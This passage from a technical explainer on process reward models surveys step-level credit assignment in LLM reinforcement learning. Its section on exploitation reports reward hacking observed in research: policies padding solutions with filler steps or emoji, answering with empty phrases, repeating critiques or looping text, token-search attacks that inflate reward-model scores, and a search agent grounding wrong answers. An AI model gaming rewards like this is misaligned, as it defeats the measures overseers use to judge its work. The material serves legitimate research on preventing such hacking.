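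The estimate is right on average for any K, but it is noisy. With eight continuations on each side, the estimate of −0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. That is precise enough to identify a serious mistake, but not to distinguish a step worth −0.1 from noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps change the chance of success little or not at all.

The method generates a lot of extra text. If each continuation is as long as the part of the solution it replaces, generating nine from the start of each step produces about 50 times the solution's length for a ten-step solution and about 450 times for a 100-step one. In the experiments, each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Better advantage estimates more than made up for the slower iterations. The larger model matched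 PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of PPO's total training time, and the smaller model did so in about one third.

The comparison also showed that PPO's second network had learned little about individual steps. When picking the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. This may explain why GRPO, which does not try to estimate the value of individual steps, can compete with PPO.

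Other methods use fewer continuations. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, OmegaPRM finds the first error by binary search, testing the middle of a solution and then the middle of whichever half contains the error. A 32-step solution then needs about five tests instead of 32. In *Attention as a Compass*, Liu and colleagues branch at only two points, chosen early in the solution from the steps to which later text pays most attention. They compute

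advantage = [ (V − V_start) + (V − V_previous) ] / √n

where V is the success rate below a branching point, V_start the rate for the whole problem, V_previous the rate at the preceding branching point and n the number of endings. If the overall rate is 0.5, the step in the example gets (−0.25 − 0.5)/√8, or about −0.27. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 66.3% with GRPO. The method also changes how many attempts each problem gets, so step values may account for only part of the gain.

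### Chance of success versus validity

A Monte Carlo value depends on the model that writes the continuations. A false step can score well if the model usually corrects it or makes a second error that cancels it, and a valid step can score badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model.

Suppose a step gets a hard label of 1 if at least one of eight continuations from it reaches the correct answer, and 0 otherwise. If the model finishes correctly 10% of the time after a certain valid step, there is a 43% chance (0.9^8) that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled 0. If the model also recovers from a certain false step 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the step is labeled 1. The labels cannot distinguish the two steps, and more continuations would not help, because the chance of success is the same after both.

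The Qwen team at Alibaba measured how much this matters. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on labels from different sources. They tested them on ProcessBench, where a scorer must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and on selection from eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | ProcessBench score (F1) | Accuracy in selection |
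| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors and worst for selection, but the differences in selection were small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. Selection counts a correct answer as a success even if the reasoning is flawed, so a scorer loses points when it rejects flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Good selection results therefore do not show that a PRM can recognize valid steps.

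The Monte Carlo PRM recognized 91% of fully correct solutions to grade-school problems but only 41% of those to olympiad problems, where the PRM trained on human labels recognized 87%. This pattern would be expected if Monte Carlo labeling marked valid steps as wrong because the model could not finish the problem. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels can also miss errors in solutions that reach the correct answer. One trained on the Math-Shepherd data caught 3.8% of these errors, while one trained on human labels caught 38.2%.

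As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues keep a solution only if the continuations and a language model judge agree on where the first error is. This removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the whole set. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on a larger filtered dataset scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in selection, where it beat majority voting. The filter cannot remove errors that the continuations and the judge share. *ConsensusBench* (2026) describes its benchmark as built on "consensus nodes". It uses several closed-source models to construct its data and acknowledges that they may introduce bias.

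A 2026 method changes how a PRM combines its step scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a model to predict h, the probability that a step is the first fatal error given that every earlier step was sound. The reward for the step is

r = log(1 − h)

Suppose each step's reward is the natural logarithm of its predicted chance of being sound. If three steps have chances of 98%, 50% and 98%, their rewards are −0.02, −0.69 and −0.02. These sum to −0.73, the logarithm of the predicted chance that the whole solution is correct (0.48). Scores therefore have the same meaning across problems and are tied to the final result.

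The method did well in beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step and extends them. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a search size of 100, it solved 64.1% of MATH-500, compared with 60.1% for an ordinary PRM and 60.7% for an outcome scorer. The paper reports that the method performed on par with answer-key rewards in reinforcement learning. But its training labels came from Math-Shepherd, so they contain the same Monte Carlo errors. Under its definition, a solution also cannot recover from a fatal error, which fits poorly with reasoning models that go back and correct themselves.

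### Progress rewards

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should not measure mathematical correctness at all. A policy may need a repetitive or even incorrect step on the way to finding an answer. They reward the change in the chance of success instead:

progress = Q_μ after the step − Q_μ before it

Q_μ is the probability that a model μ, called the prover, completes the solution correctly. Progress, the change in Q_μ after a step, is a better reward than Q_μ itself because a bad step in a promising solution can still leave a high chance of success. If the reward were Q_μ, a step that lowers the chance from 0.90 to 0.85 would earn more than one that raises it from 0.30 to 0.50.

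Using the policy itself as the prover adds nothing new to the outcome reward, because the policy gradient already reinforces each step, on average, according to how much it improves the policy's chance of success. The gains from *VinePPO* are consistent with this, since it uses the policy's own progress to replace a poor estimate of the advantage, which makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction.

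A different prover changes the direction, but it needs to be neither too weak nor too strong. One convenient family is best-of-K, which makes K attempts and succeeds if any is correct, with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K when each attempt succeeds with probability p. Suppose a step lowers the policy's own chance from 0.30 to 0.15:

| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
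| The policy, one attempt | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Best of 4 | 0.76 | 0.48 | −0.28 |
| Best of 32 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The mistake is easier to see with four attempts than with 32, which nearly hide it because the prover succeeds either way. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that the guaranteed improvement grows with how much the prover's progress varies between the steps the policy might take, and shrinks if the prover ranks those steps very differently from the policy. A weaker model can meet both conditions, and in their training runs a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for a 9-billion-parameter policy.

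A network that predicts the progress avoids the need to run continuations throughout training. It learns from solutions sampled from the prover beforehand, with the prover's success rate estimated at many points. Beam search guided by this network was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome scorer. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and needed about a sixth of the samples. Earlier automatic PRMs had improved on outcome scorers by only 1–2%.

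Progress rewards can credit the correct early steps of a failed rollout, which GRPO would penalize. But Setlur and colleagues kept the prover fixed in their experiments, and the policy outperformed it within a few updates. They expect updating the prover to help but did not test this.

### Implicit process rewards

Continuations are unnecessary if a model trained only on final results can provide token scores as a by-product. PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), is based on this idea. It uses a reward model π_φ, which is itself a language model, and a frozen reference model π_ref. The score for token t of a rollout is

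r_t = β · log [ π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here x is the problem, y_t the token, y_<t the text before it and β a scaling constant. If β is 0.05 and the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.4 where the reference gives 0.2, the score is 0.05 × ln 2, or +0.035. Swapping the two probabilities makes the score −0.035.

To train the reward model, the trainer adds up the scores of all tokens in a rollout and converts the sum into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. It then adjusts π_φ to raise this probability for rollouts that passed the checker and lower it for those that failed. This requires no step labels. The reward model can learn from the same rollouts as the policy, so PRIME updates both throughout training. This adds one pass through each of the two models and an update to one of them, which takes much less computation than generating continuations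 from every step.

Because of how the formula splits the total, the token scores up to any point sum to a weighted average of the model's predicted final reward over the ways the reference model might continue, with more weight on the better endings. Each token's score is therefore the change in that average, much like a progress reward. This identity guarantees that the token scores agree with the reward model's predictions of the outcome, but it holds even if those predictions are wrong.

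Tests of fixed implicit reward models suggest they locate errors poorly. EurusPRM, a pair of such models, scored about 31 on ProcessBench in the Qwen team's tests. In over 40% of responses, the lowest score fell on the last step, where the answer usually is, so the models behaved partly like outcome scorers. In the beam search comparison from *Linking Process to Outcome*, an implicit reward model reached 52.6%, compared with 60.7% for the outcome scorer. These tests are only indirect evidence about PRIME, because PRIME keeps updating its reward model as the policy changes.

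### Models that write a critique first

An ordinary PRM outputs a number immediately, while a generative reward model first writes an analysis of the solution, then gives a verdict. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds that generative models usually judge better than number-only models built on the same base, but score more slowly. Reasoning ability seems to help too. In the Qwen team's tests, the reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o and 78.3 for the best dedicated PRM. These models date from 2024 or early 2025.

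*DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek-AI, November 2025) applies this approach to whole proofs. The company had used final-answer rewards to train DeepSeek-R1, but says it dropped them here because a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, and because many mathematical tasks ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to check.

Its proof checker reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. Experts scored an initial set of proofs, and the checker learned by reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on

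1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Under this reward, when an expert has given a proof 0, the checker can get full reward by also giving it 0, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained a second checker, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in the first checker's analysis exist and justify the score, and made this judgement part of the first checker's reward. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier both supplied part of the reward and measured the result, this is weaker evidence of improvement than an independent human rating would have been.

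DeepSeek-AI then trained the proof-writing policy on the checker's scores. Part of the policy's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so reporting a flaw earned more reward than concealing it. As the proofs improved, they became harder to check. DeepSeek-AI responded by labeling new proofs automatically, running the checker many times on each one and using the meta-verifier to confirm the reported flaws. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced the human ones entirely.

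The critique can identify a particular line, but the policy receives one score for the whole proof. Critiques, rubric rewards and the self-judging in *DeepSeek-V4* all improve what the reward measures, but the resulting score doesn't indicate which tokens to credit.

### Token-level signals from a teacher model

On-policy distillation scores each token of the policy's rollout by how likely a teacher model, usually a stronger or more specialized one, finds it. A common form of the signal is

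signal = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The signal is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the policy does. In the crate problem, suppose the policy has written "60 − 8 =" and gives the correct 52 a probability of 0.40 and the mistaken 48 a probability of 0.10. If the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.001, 52 gets a signal of +0.91 and 48 gets −4.6. After the mistake, both models give 12 a high probability as the continuation of "48 ÷ 4 =", so its signal is close to 0. The policy is therefore penalized for the subtraction but not for the division that follows. GRPO can't separate the two steps because it gives every token in a response the same advantage.

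The signal penalises disagreement with the teacher, whatever the reason. If the teacher gives a harmless choice of words a probability of 0.001 where the policy gives 0.10, the penalty is the same 4.6 points as for the arithmetic error. An error that the teacher would also make receives no penalty. Averaged over the policy's own text, the signal reaches its maximum of 0 when the two models have identical probabilities, so distillation by itself moves the policy towards the teacher and provides no incentive to surpass it. Setlur and colleagues point out that a progress reward does not have this limit, because it uses the prover to compare steps and does not train the policy to copy the prover.

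Distillation takes little computation because the teacher processes each rollout once and generates nothing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, using an 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation took about 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, while reinforcement learning took about 17,900 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the teacher, which the methods in *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* also require.

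| Signal | What it measures | Labels it needs | Can it be computed during training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM trained on human labels | Whether a step looks valid | Human judgements of steps | Scores yes, labels no |
| PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels | Whether a model can still reach the right answer | Answer key | Yes, after labeling in advance |
| Monte Carlo step value | Change in the policy's own chance of success | Answer key | Yes, with many extra continuations |
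| Conditional reward | Chance that a step is sound if the earlier ones are | Correctness of the answer and position of the first error | Yes, after labeling in advance |
| Progress reward | Change in a prover's chance of success | Answer key | Yes, with a network trained in advance |
| Implicit process reward | Change in a predicted outcome, token by token | Correctness of the answer | Yes, and the reward model can keep learning |
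| Written proof check | Validity of the whole proof, with flaws listed | Expert scores at first, automatic ones later | Yes, but each check requires a long analysis |
| On-policy distillation | Agreement with a teacher on each token | None, but it needs a trained teacher | Yes, with one teacher pass per rollout |

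## How step-level signals are exploited

A policy can often raise its total step reward by writing more steps. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives every step 0.8 and the trainer adds up the scores. A five-step solution scores 4.0, but if the policy pads it to twelve steps by restating the problem and repeating a calculation, it scores 9.6. None of the extra steps is wrong, so a PRM that only looks for errors would not penalize them. Adding 1 point for a correct answer hardly helps, because the padded solution with a wrong answer still scores 9.6, compared with 5.0 for the short solution with a correct one.

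### Potential-based shaping

Researchers met this problem long before they trained reasoning models. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

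In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the trainer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth. It can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and makes the bonus depend on how the potential changes:

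F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the move, s′ the situation after it, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If each move forward raises the potential by 3, each move back lowers it by 3. With γ = 1, a round trip earns no net bonus and loses 2 points. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of bonus, called potential-based shaping, never changes which policies are best. They also proved that any other kind of added reward changes the best policy in some environment. Müller and Kudenko (2025) note that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best ones.

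When γ is 1, the potentials in the middle cancel, and the total bonus for a solution is

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Extra steps therefore add no reward. However, the guarantee holds only if every finished solution has the same potential, such as 0. If the designer uses the PRM's score as the potential for finished solutions too, padding still adds no reward, but the policy can get more reward by ending with text that the PRM overrates.

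The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. From any point in a solution, the remaining bonus totals −Φ(s), whatever the policy writes next. Shaping therefore works like the baseline that a trainer subtracts from the reward. It can speed up learning if Φ predicts success well, but it can't make the policy prefer a valid argument to a lucky guess with the same answer. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves a similar result for algorithms that learn a value for each action: adding the bonus has the same effect as starting from different value estimates. Developers who want step rewards to change what the policy eventually prefers have to give up the guarantee.

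### Padding in practice and two repairs

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed step padding in a training run described in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems, adding a PRM's step scores to a reward for the correct answer. The PRM had been trained on labels generated automatically by sampling several continuations of each partial solution.

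The policy wrote longer solutions with more and more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 without doing any of the work. It continued with single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The total return was 146, while a correct answer was worth only 5.

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score r and removes anything above zero:

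clipped reward = min(r − η, 0)

If η is 0.7, a step that scores 0.8 earns 0 and one that scores 0.2 earns −0.5. The sum can never exceed 0, so padding can't raise it. In the opening example, the five-step and twelve-step solutions both earn 0.

Delta subtracts the score of the next step:

delta reward for step k = r_k − r_(k+1)

The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no step reward because the answer reward covers it. The scores of the steps between the first and the last cancel out, so the step rewards for the whole solution add up to r_1, the score of the first step. In the example, this is 0.8 for both solutions.

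Delta resembles potential-based shaping, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to r_k plus the answer reward. The credit for a step therefore includes its own score, so the 1999 guarantee does not apply. Delta also gives the model a reason to delay answering, because an extra filler step gets credit for its score while the final step gets none. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because filler then earns at most 0.

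The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark when the model always picks its most likely next token:

| Reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + PRM scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

The repairs prevented the collapse, but across six models, combining them raised accuracy on sampled answers by only 0.4 to 1.8 points over the answer reward alone.

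Simpler defenses did worse. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the closing sentence. With a fixed penalty per step, all three padded versions could still earn more reward than the original. Averaging the step scores instead of adding them failed when the closing sentence was repeated. If that sentence scores 0.95 and the other steps 0.8, each repetition raises the average.

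### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

When developers use a PRM to select among finished solutions, they often judge each one by its lowest step score. During training, they usually add the scores. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that this mismatch is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. Their method, PURE, trains the policy to maximize the lowest score:

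value of a solution = min(r_1, …, r_n)

Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the minimum as its credit, and later steps get 0. In practice, the trainer uses a smooth version that weights low scores more heavily:

r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T)

As the constant T approaches 0, only the weakest step counts. The experiments used T = 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps describe a plan, and the other six carry it out. The PRM gives negative scores to steps it considers wrong. The table shows each step's credit, with T set to 1 and no baseline:

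| Step | PRM score | Credit when scores are added | Credit under PURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Adding the step scores strongly reinforces the plan and discourages every step that carries it out, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. PURE instead discourages the whole solution, most strongly at the first error.

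This difference had a large effect in training. Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before this training, the model averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. When they added the step scores together, training collapsed at training step 25, and the average had fallen to about 30% by step 80. With PURE, the best checkpoint reached 49.3% without any answer key, compared with 48.3% when rewarding only correct final answers. PURE also matched the accuracy of answer-only training in about 30% as many steps.

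PURE delayed reward hacking, though a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), credits it with suppressing the problem. Hacking eventually appeared in every run that relied only on the PRM. In the main run, it began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

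Summing step scores encourages too many steps, but rewarding a response by its weakest step encourages too few, because adding a step can never raise the minimum. A real solution whose weakest step scores 0.6 gets a lower reward than a single polite phrase that scores 0.9. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the phrase's score can't reflect that no solution follows.

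The baseline can create a similar problem. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score from each step's score, which penalized solutions with more steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, so the PRM had no separate steps to score.

They also doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that had answer keys for a tenth of the problems. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The PRM did not catch the repetition because its training data contained no similar responses. Giving these responses a reward of 0 helped little, since the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the repetition detector missed.

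### The *Reward Under Attack* experiments

A better way of combining scores can't correct errors in the scores themselves. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two families of PRM for such errors. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success, so they used its score at the last step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to detect the first wrong step, so they used its lowest step score. Neither method adds up the scores, so padding a solution with extra steps would not by itself raise its reward.

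The first test made controlled changes to existing solutions and questions. The table shows the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

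Both models rightly ignored rephrasing, but Skywork's score barely changed in response to false assumptions, and Qwen gave almost the same score when there was no question. The results for unrelated questions are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as reliably penalizing them, with a typical drop of about 0.8, and Qwen as mostly missing them, but the averages suggest the opposite.

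The second test used the PRM's gradients to search for tokens that would raise its score when added to a flawed solution. With 100 added tokens, the small Skywork model's average score on eight solutions rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same tokens raised its score on eight solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model was much less vulnerable, and its average score on the first set reached only 0.35.

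The search failed against Qwen: with 100 tokens, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the weakest-step rule protects Qwen, because raising one step's score lowers another's. The failure is only weak evidence of robustness, since a search that ends below its starting point may be a poor search.

For the third test, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using only the PRM's score as the reward. The abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but this combines two different runs:

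| PRM used as the reward | PRM score after training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | above 0.8 | at most 3–4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 | 0% |

The policy trained against Skywork's PRM wrote elaborate but flawed solutions, while the one trained against Qwen's PRM converged in fewer than 100 training steps on a single output: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical claim, so it has no wrong step. Qwen's PRM had resisted the token search, but the policy exploited the same weakness that had ended the PURE run.

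Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain under Skywork came from style. On problems from the 2025 exam, the original model's solutions averaged 0.246 and the trained policy's 0.641. When they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. Style therefore accounted for

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43% of the gain

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can't reflect much real improvement because accuracy was near zero. There is also evidence that rewarding visible reasoning can make it less informative to people overseeing the model.

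The training test used problems so hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that accuracy might have stayed near zero under any reward. It included no comparison run with an answer key, and it didn't combine the PRM with an outcome reward, as many developers would. An outcome reward would have given the empty sentence no credit, though on problems this hard it would rarely have rewarded anything else either. The experiment shows that these PRM scores can rise without correct answers, but not how often this happens when a policy can solve some of its problems.

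### Repeated critiques

Models that write critiques can also exploit step-level rewards. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, criticize them and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons, so they also rewarded critiques that matched those written by people.

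The first measure of similarity was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Writing more criticisms can't lower recall, so the model wrote far too many. The F1 score replaced recall because it also counts the share of the model's points that match the human's. If a person makes two points and the model makes 20 that include both, recall is 100% but F1 is only 18%.

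This also failed in longer runs. The model learned to repeat the same critique, and its critique reward kept rising while its choices got worse. This happened even though the model received the critique bonus only when its choice was correct. Wang and colleagues changed the scorer's instructions so that it first checks for repeated arguments.

### Degenerate text in on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation has no separate reward model to fool, but the teacher's token probabilities act as a reward. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a run in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. The table compares their answers on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026:

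| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,090 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
| Cut off at the length limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Severely repetitive | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose, but nearly every response ran until the software cut it off. The teacher almost never writes like this. To see why the student did, Cui and colleagues ranked the student's original responses by the average signal the teacher gave their tokens. The highest-ranked responses were longer and more repetitive than the rest, and almost none were correct. Training then made this kind of response common. Teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters scored responses in a similar way, so a larger teacher did not solve the problem.

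A plausible explanation is that repetition is easy to predict. The teacher's signal on the student's own text is negative on average. Once the text starts to loop, both models give the next token a probability close to 1, so their log-probabilities barely differ and the signal is close to 0. If 1,000 ordinary tokens average −0.30 and 7,000 looping tokens average −0.01, the whole response averages about −0.05, much better than the ordinary tokens alone. Looping therefore improves the score as padding does, but by diluting a penalty instead of adding to a reward.

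The collapse does not always happen. With another teacher and student, distillation raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition, and the teacher's signal favored correct and shorter responses from the start. In the setup that collapsed, the student recovered when Cui and colleagues excluded responses that reached the length limit from the update. Its average over four benchmarks was 13.2% instead of 10.2%, even though only about a tenth of its responses still contributed to training. Fine-tuning the student on worked examples beforehand prevented the collapse. These experiments covered only small models and mathematics.

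### A search agent rewarded for good habits

Hand-written rules for good behavior are open to the same kind of exploitation. The run that Verma describes, in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, used no PRM. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms that a program computed from the search agent's transcript:

reward = answer F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

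Each of the last four terms has its own weight. Answer F1 measures how well the words of the answer match the reference, and grounding measures how well they match the passages the agent retrieved. The penalties cover the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

An agent can do well on the last four terms with a wrong answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could search once, copy "Sydney" from a retrieved page and stop. The answer would be fully grounded, with little searching and no redundancy. The logs fit this pattern. At step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, this fell to 19.9%, while grounding was about 88% and the agent made about one search per question. At step 1,302, its responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Doubling the length limit only postponed the collapse to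 step 1,416.

Verma blames adding the reward terms together, because each term gives reward whether or not the answer is right. This explains the falling accuracy well, but the evidence that it caused the final collapse is mixed. A run with answer F1 as the only reward also collapsed, with the agent making excessive tool calls, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. In a later comparison, a run that still added the terms together got worse but did not collapse.

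## Combining step-level rewards with the final-answer reward

In Verma's search agent, the trainer added the reward terms, so the agent could score well on the other terms even when its answer was wrong. Other ways of combining rewards give the final answer either more influence or less, and they differ mainly in what happens when the answer check and the step scores disagree.

Suppose a group contains four rollouts of five steps each, and a step checker scores each rollout by its share of valid steps. The table shows the advantage of each rollout under the plain outcome reward and under three combinations explained below:

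| Rollout | Valid steps | Outcome only | PROGRS | Weighted sum | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, sound | 5 of 5 | +1.00 | +2.00 | +1.40 | +1.73 |
| Right answer, unsound | 2 of 5 | +1.00 | +1.40 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, mostly sound | 4 of 5 | −1.00 | −0.70 | +0.20 | −0.58 |
| Wrong answer, unsound | 1 of 5 | −1.00 | −1.30 | −1.40 | −0.58 |

The outcome reward reinforces both right answers equally, while PROGRS reinforces the one with sound reasoning more strongly. The weighted sum reinforces the wrong answer with mostly sound reasoning and discourages the right answer with unsound reasoning. The gate reinforces only the rollout with no errors.

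### Ranking rollouts that share an outcome

PROGRS keeps the answer check in charge and uses step scores mainly to rank rollouts with the same outcome. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

final advantage = outcome advantage + λ × bonus

bonus for a right answer = S

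bonus for a wrong answer = S − (average S of the wrong answers in the group)

Here S is the step score for the whole rollout, and λ, which is 1 in the table, sets the strength of the bonus. The two wrong rollouts have an average step score of 0.5, so their bonuses are +0.3 and −0.3.

Centering subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions to the same problem, and is meant to reduce the bonus for wrong solutions that look convincing. In one example, the policy had to maximize a ratio involving four positive variables. It assumed that all four were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The solution was orderly and got a step score of 0.736. The wrong solutions averaged 0.643, so centering cut the bonus to 0.093.

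Centered scores also provide a signal when every rollout in a group is wrong. The outcome advantages are then all 0, but the step scores still separate better attempts from worse ones. The policy learns from a problem that would contribute nothing under GRPO, but it does so by reinforcing wrong answers that score above average.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of the MATH training problems. A frozen PRM with 7 billion parameters scored the steps, and the trainer lowered the score of any three-step stretch in which the step scores varied sharply. The outcome-only baseline used *DAPO*. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten runs:

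| Benchmark | Outcome only, 8 rollouts | Outcome only, 16 rollouts | PROGRS, 8 rollouts | PROGRS without centering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 68.4 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 67.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 31.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 30.8 |
| MinervaMath | 14.6 | 18.8 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 8.3 |

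PROGRS beat both baselines on five of the six benchmarks. The AIME results mean little, since each year has only 30 problems and a 3.3-point difference is one problem. Without centering, training with the step scores did slightly worse than outcome-only training on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

In PROGRS, the trainer centers by subtracting a number only from wrong rollouts. This pushes the policy away from wrong answers, so centering strengthens the outcome reward as well as reducing noise. In the four-rollout example, the right answers average +1.70 under PROGRS and +1.00 under the plain outcome reward, while the wrong answers average −1.00 under both. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centering makes the average update less noisy without changing it, which would be true if the trainer subtracted the same number from every rollout.

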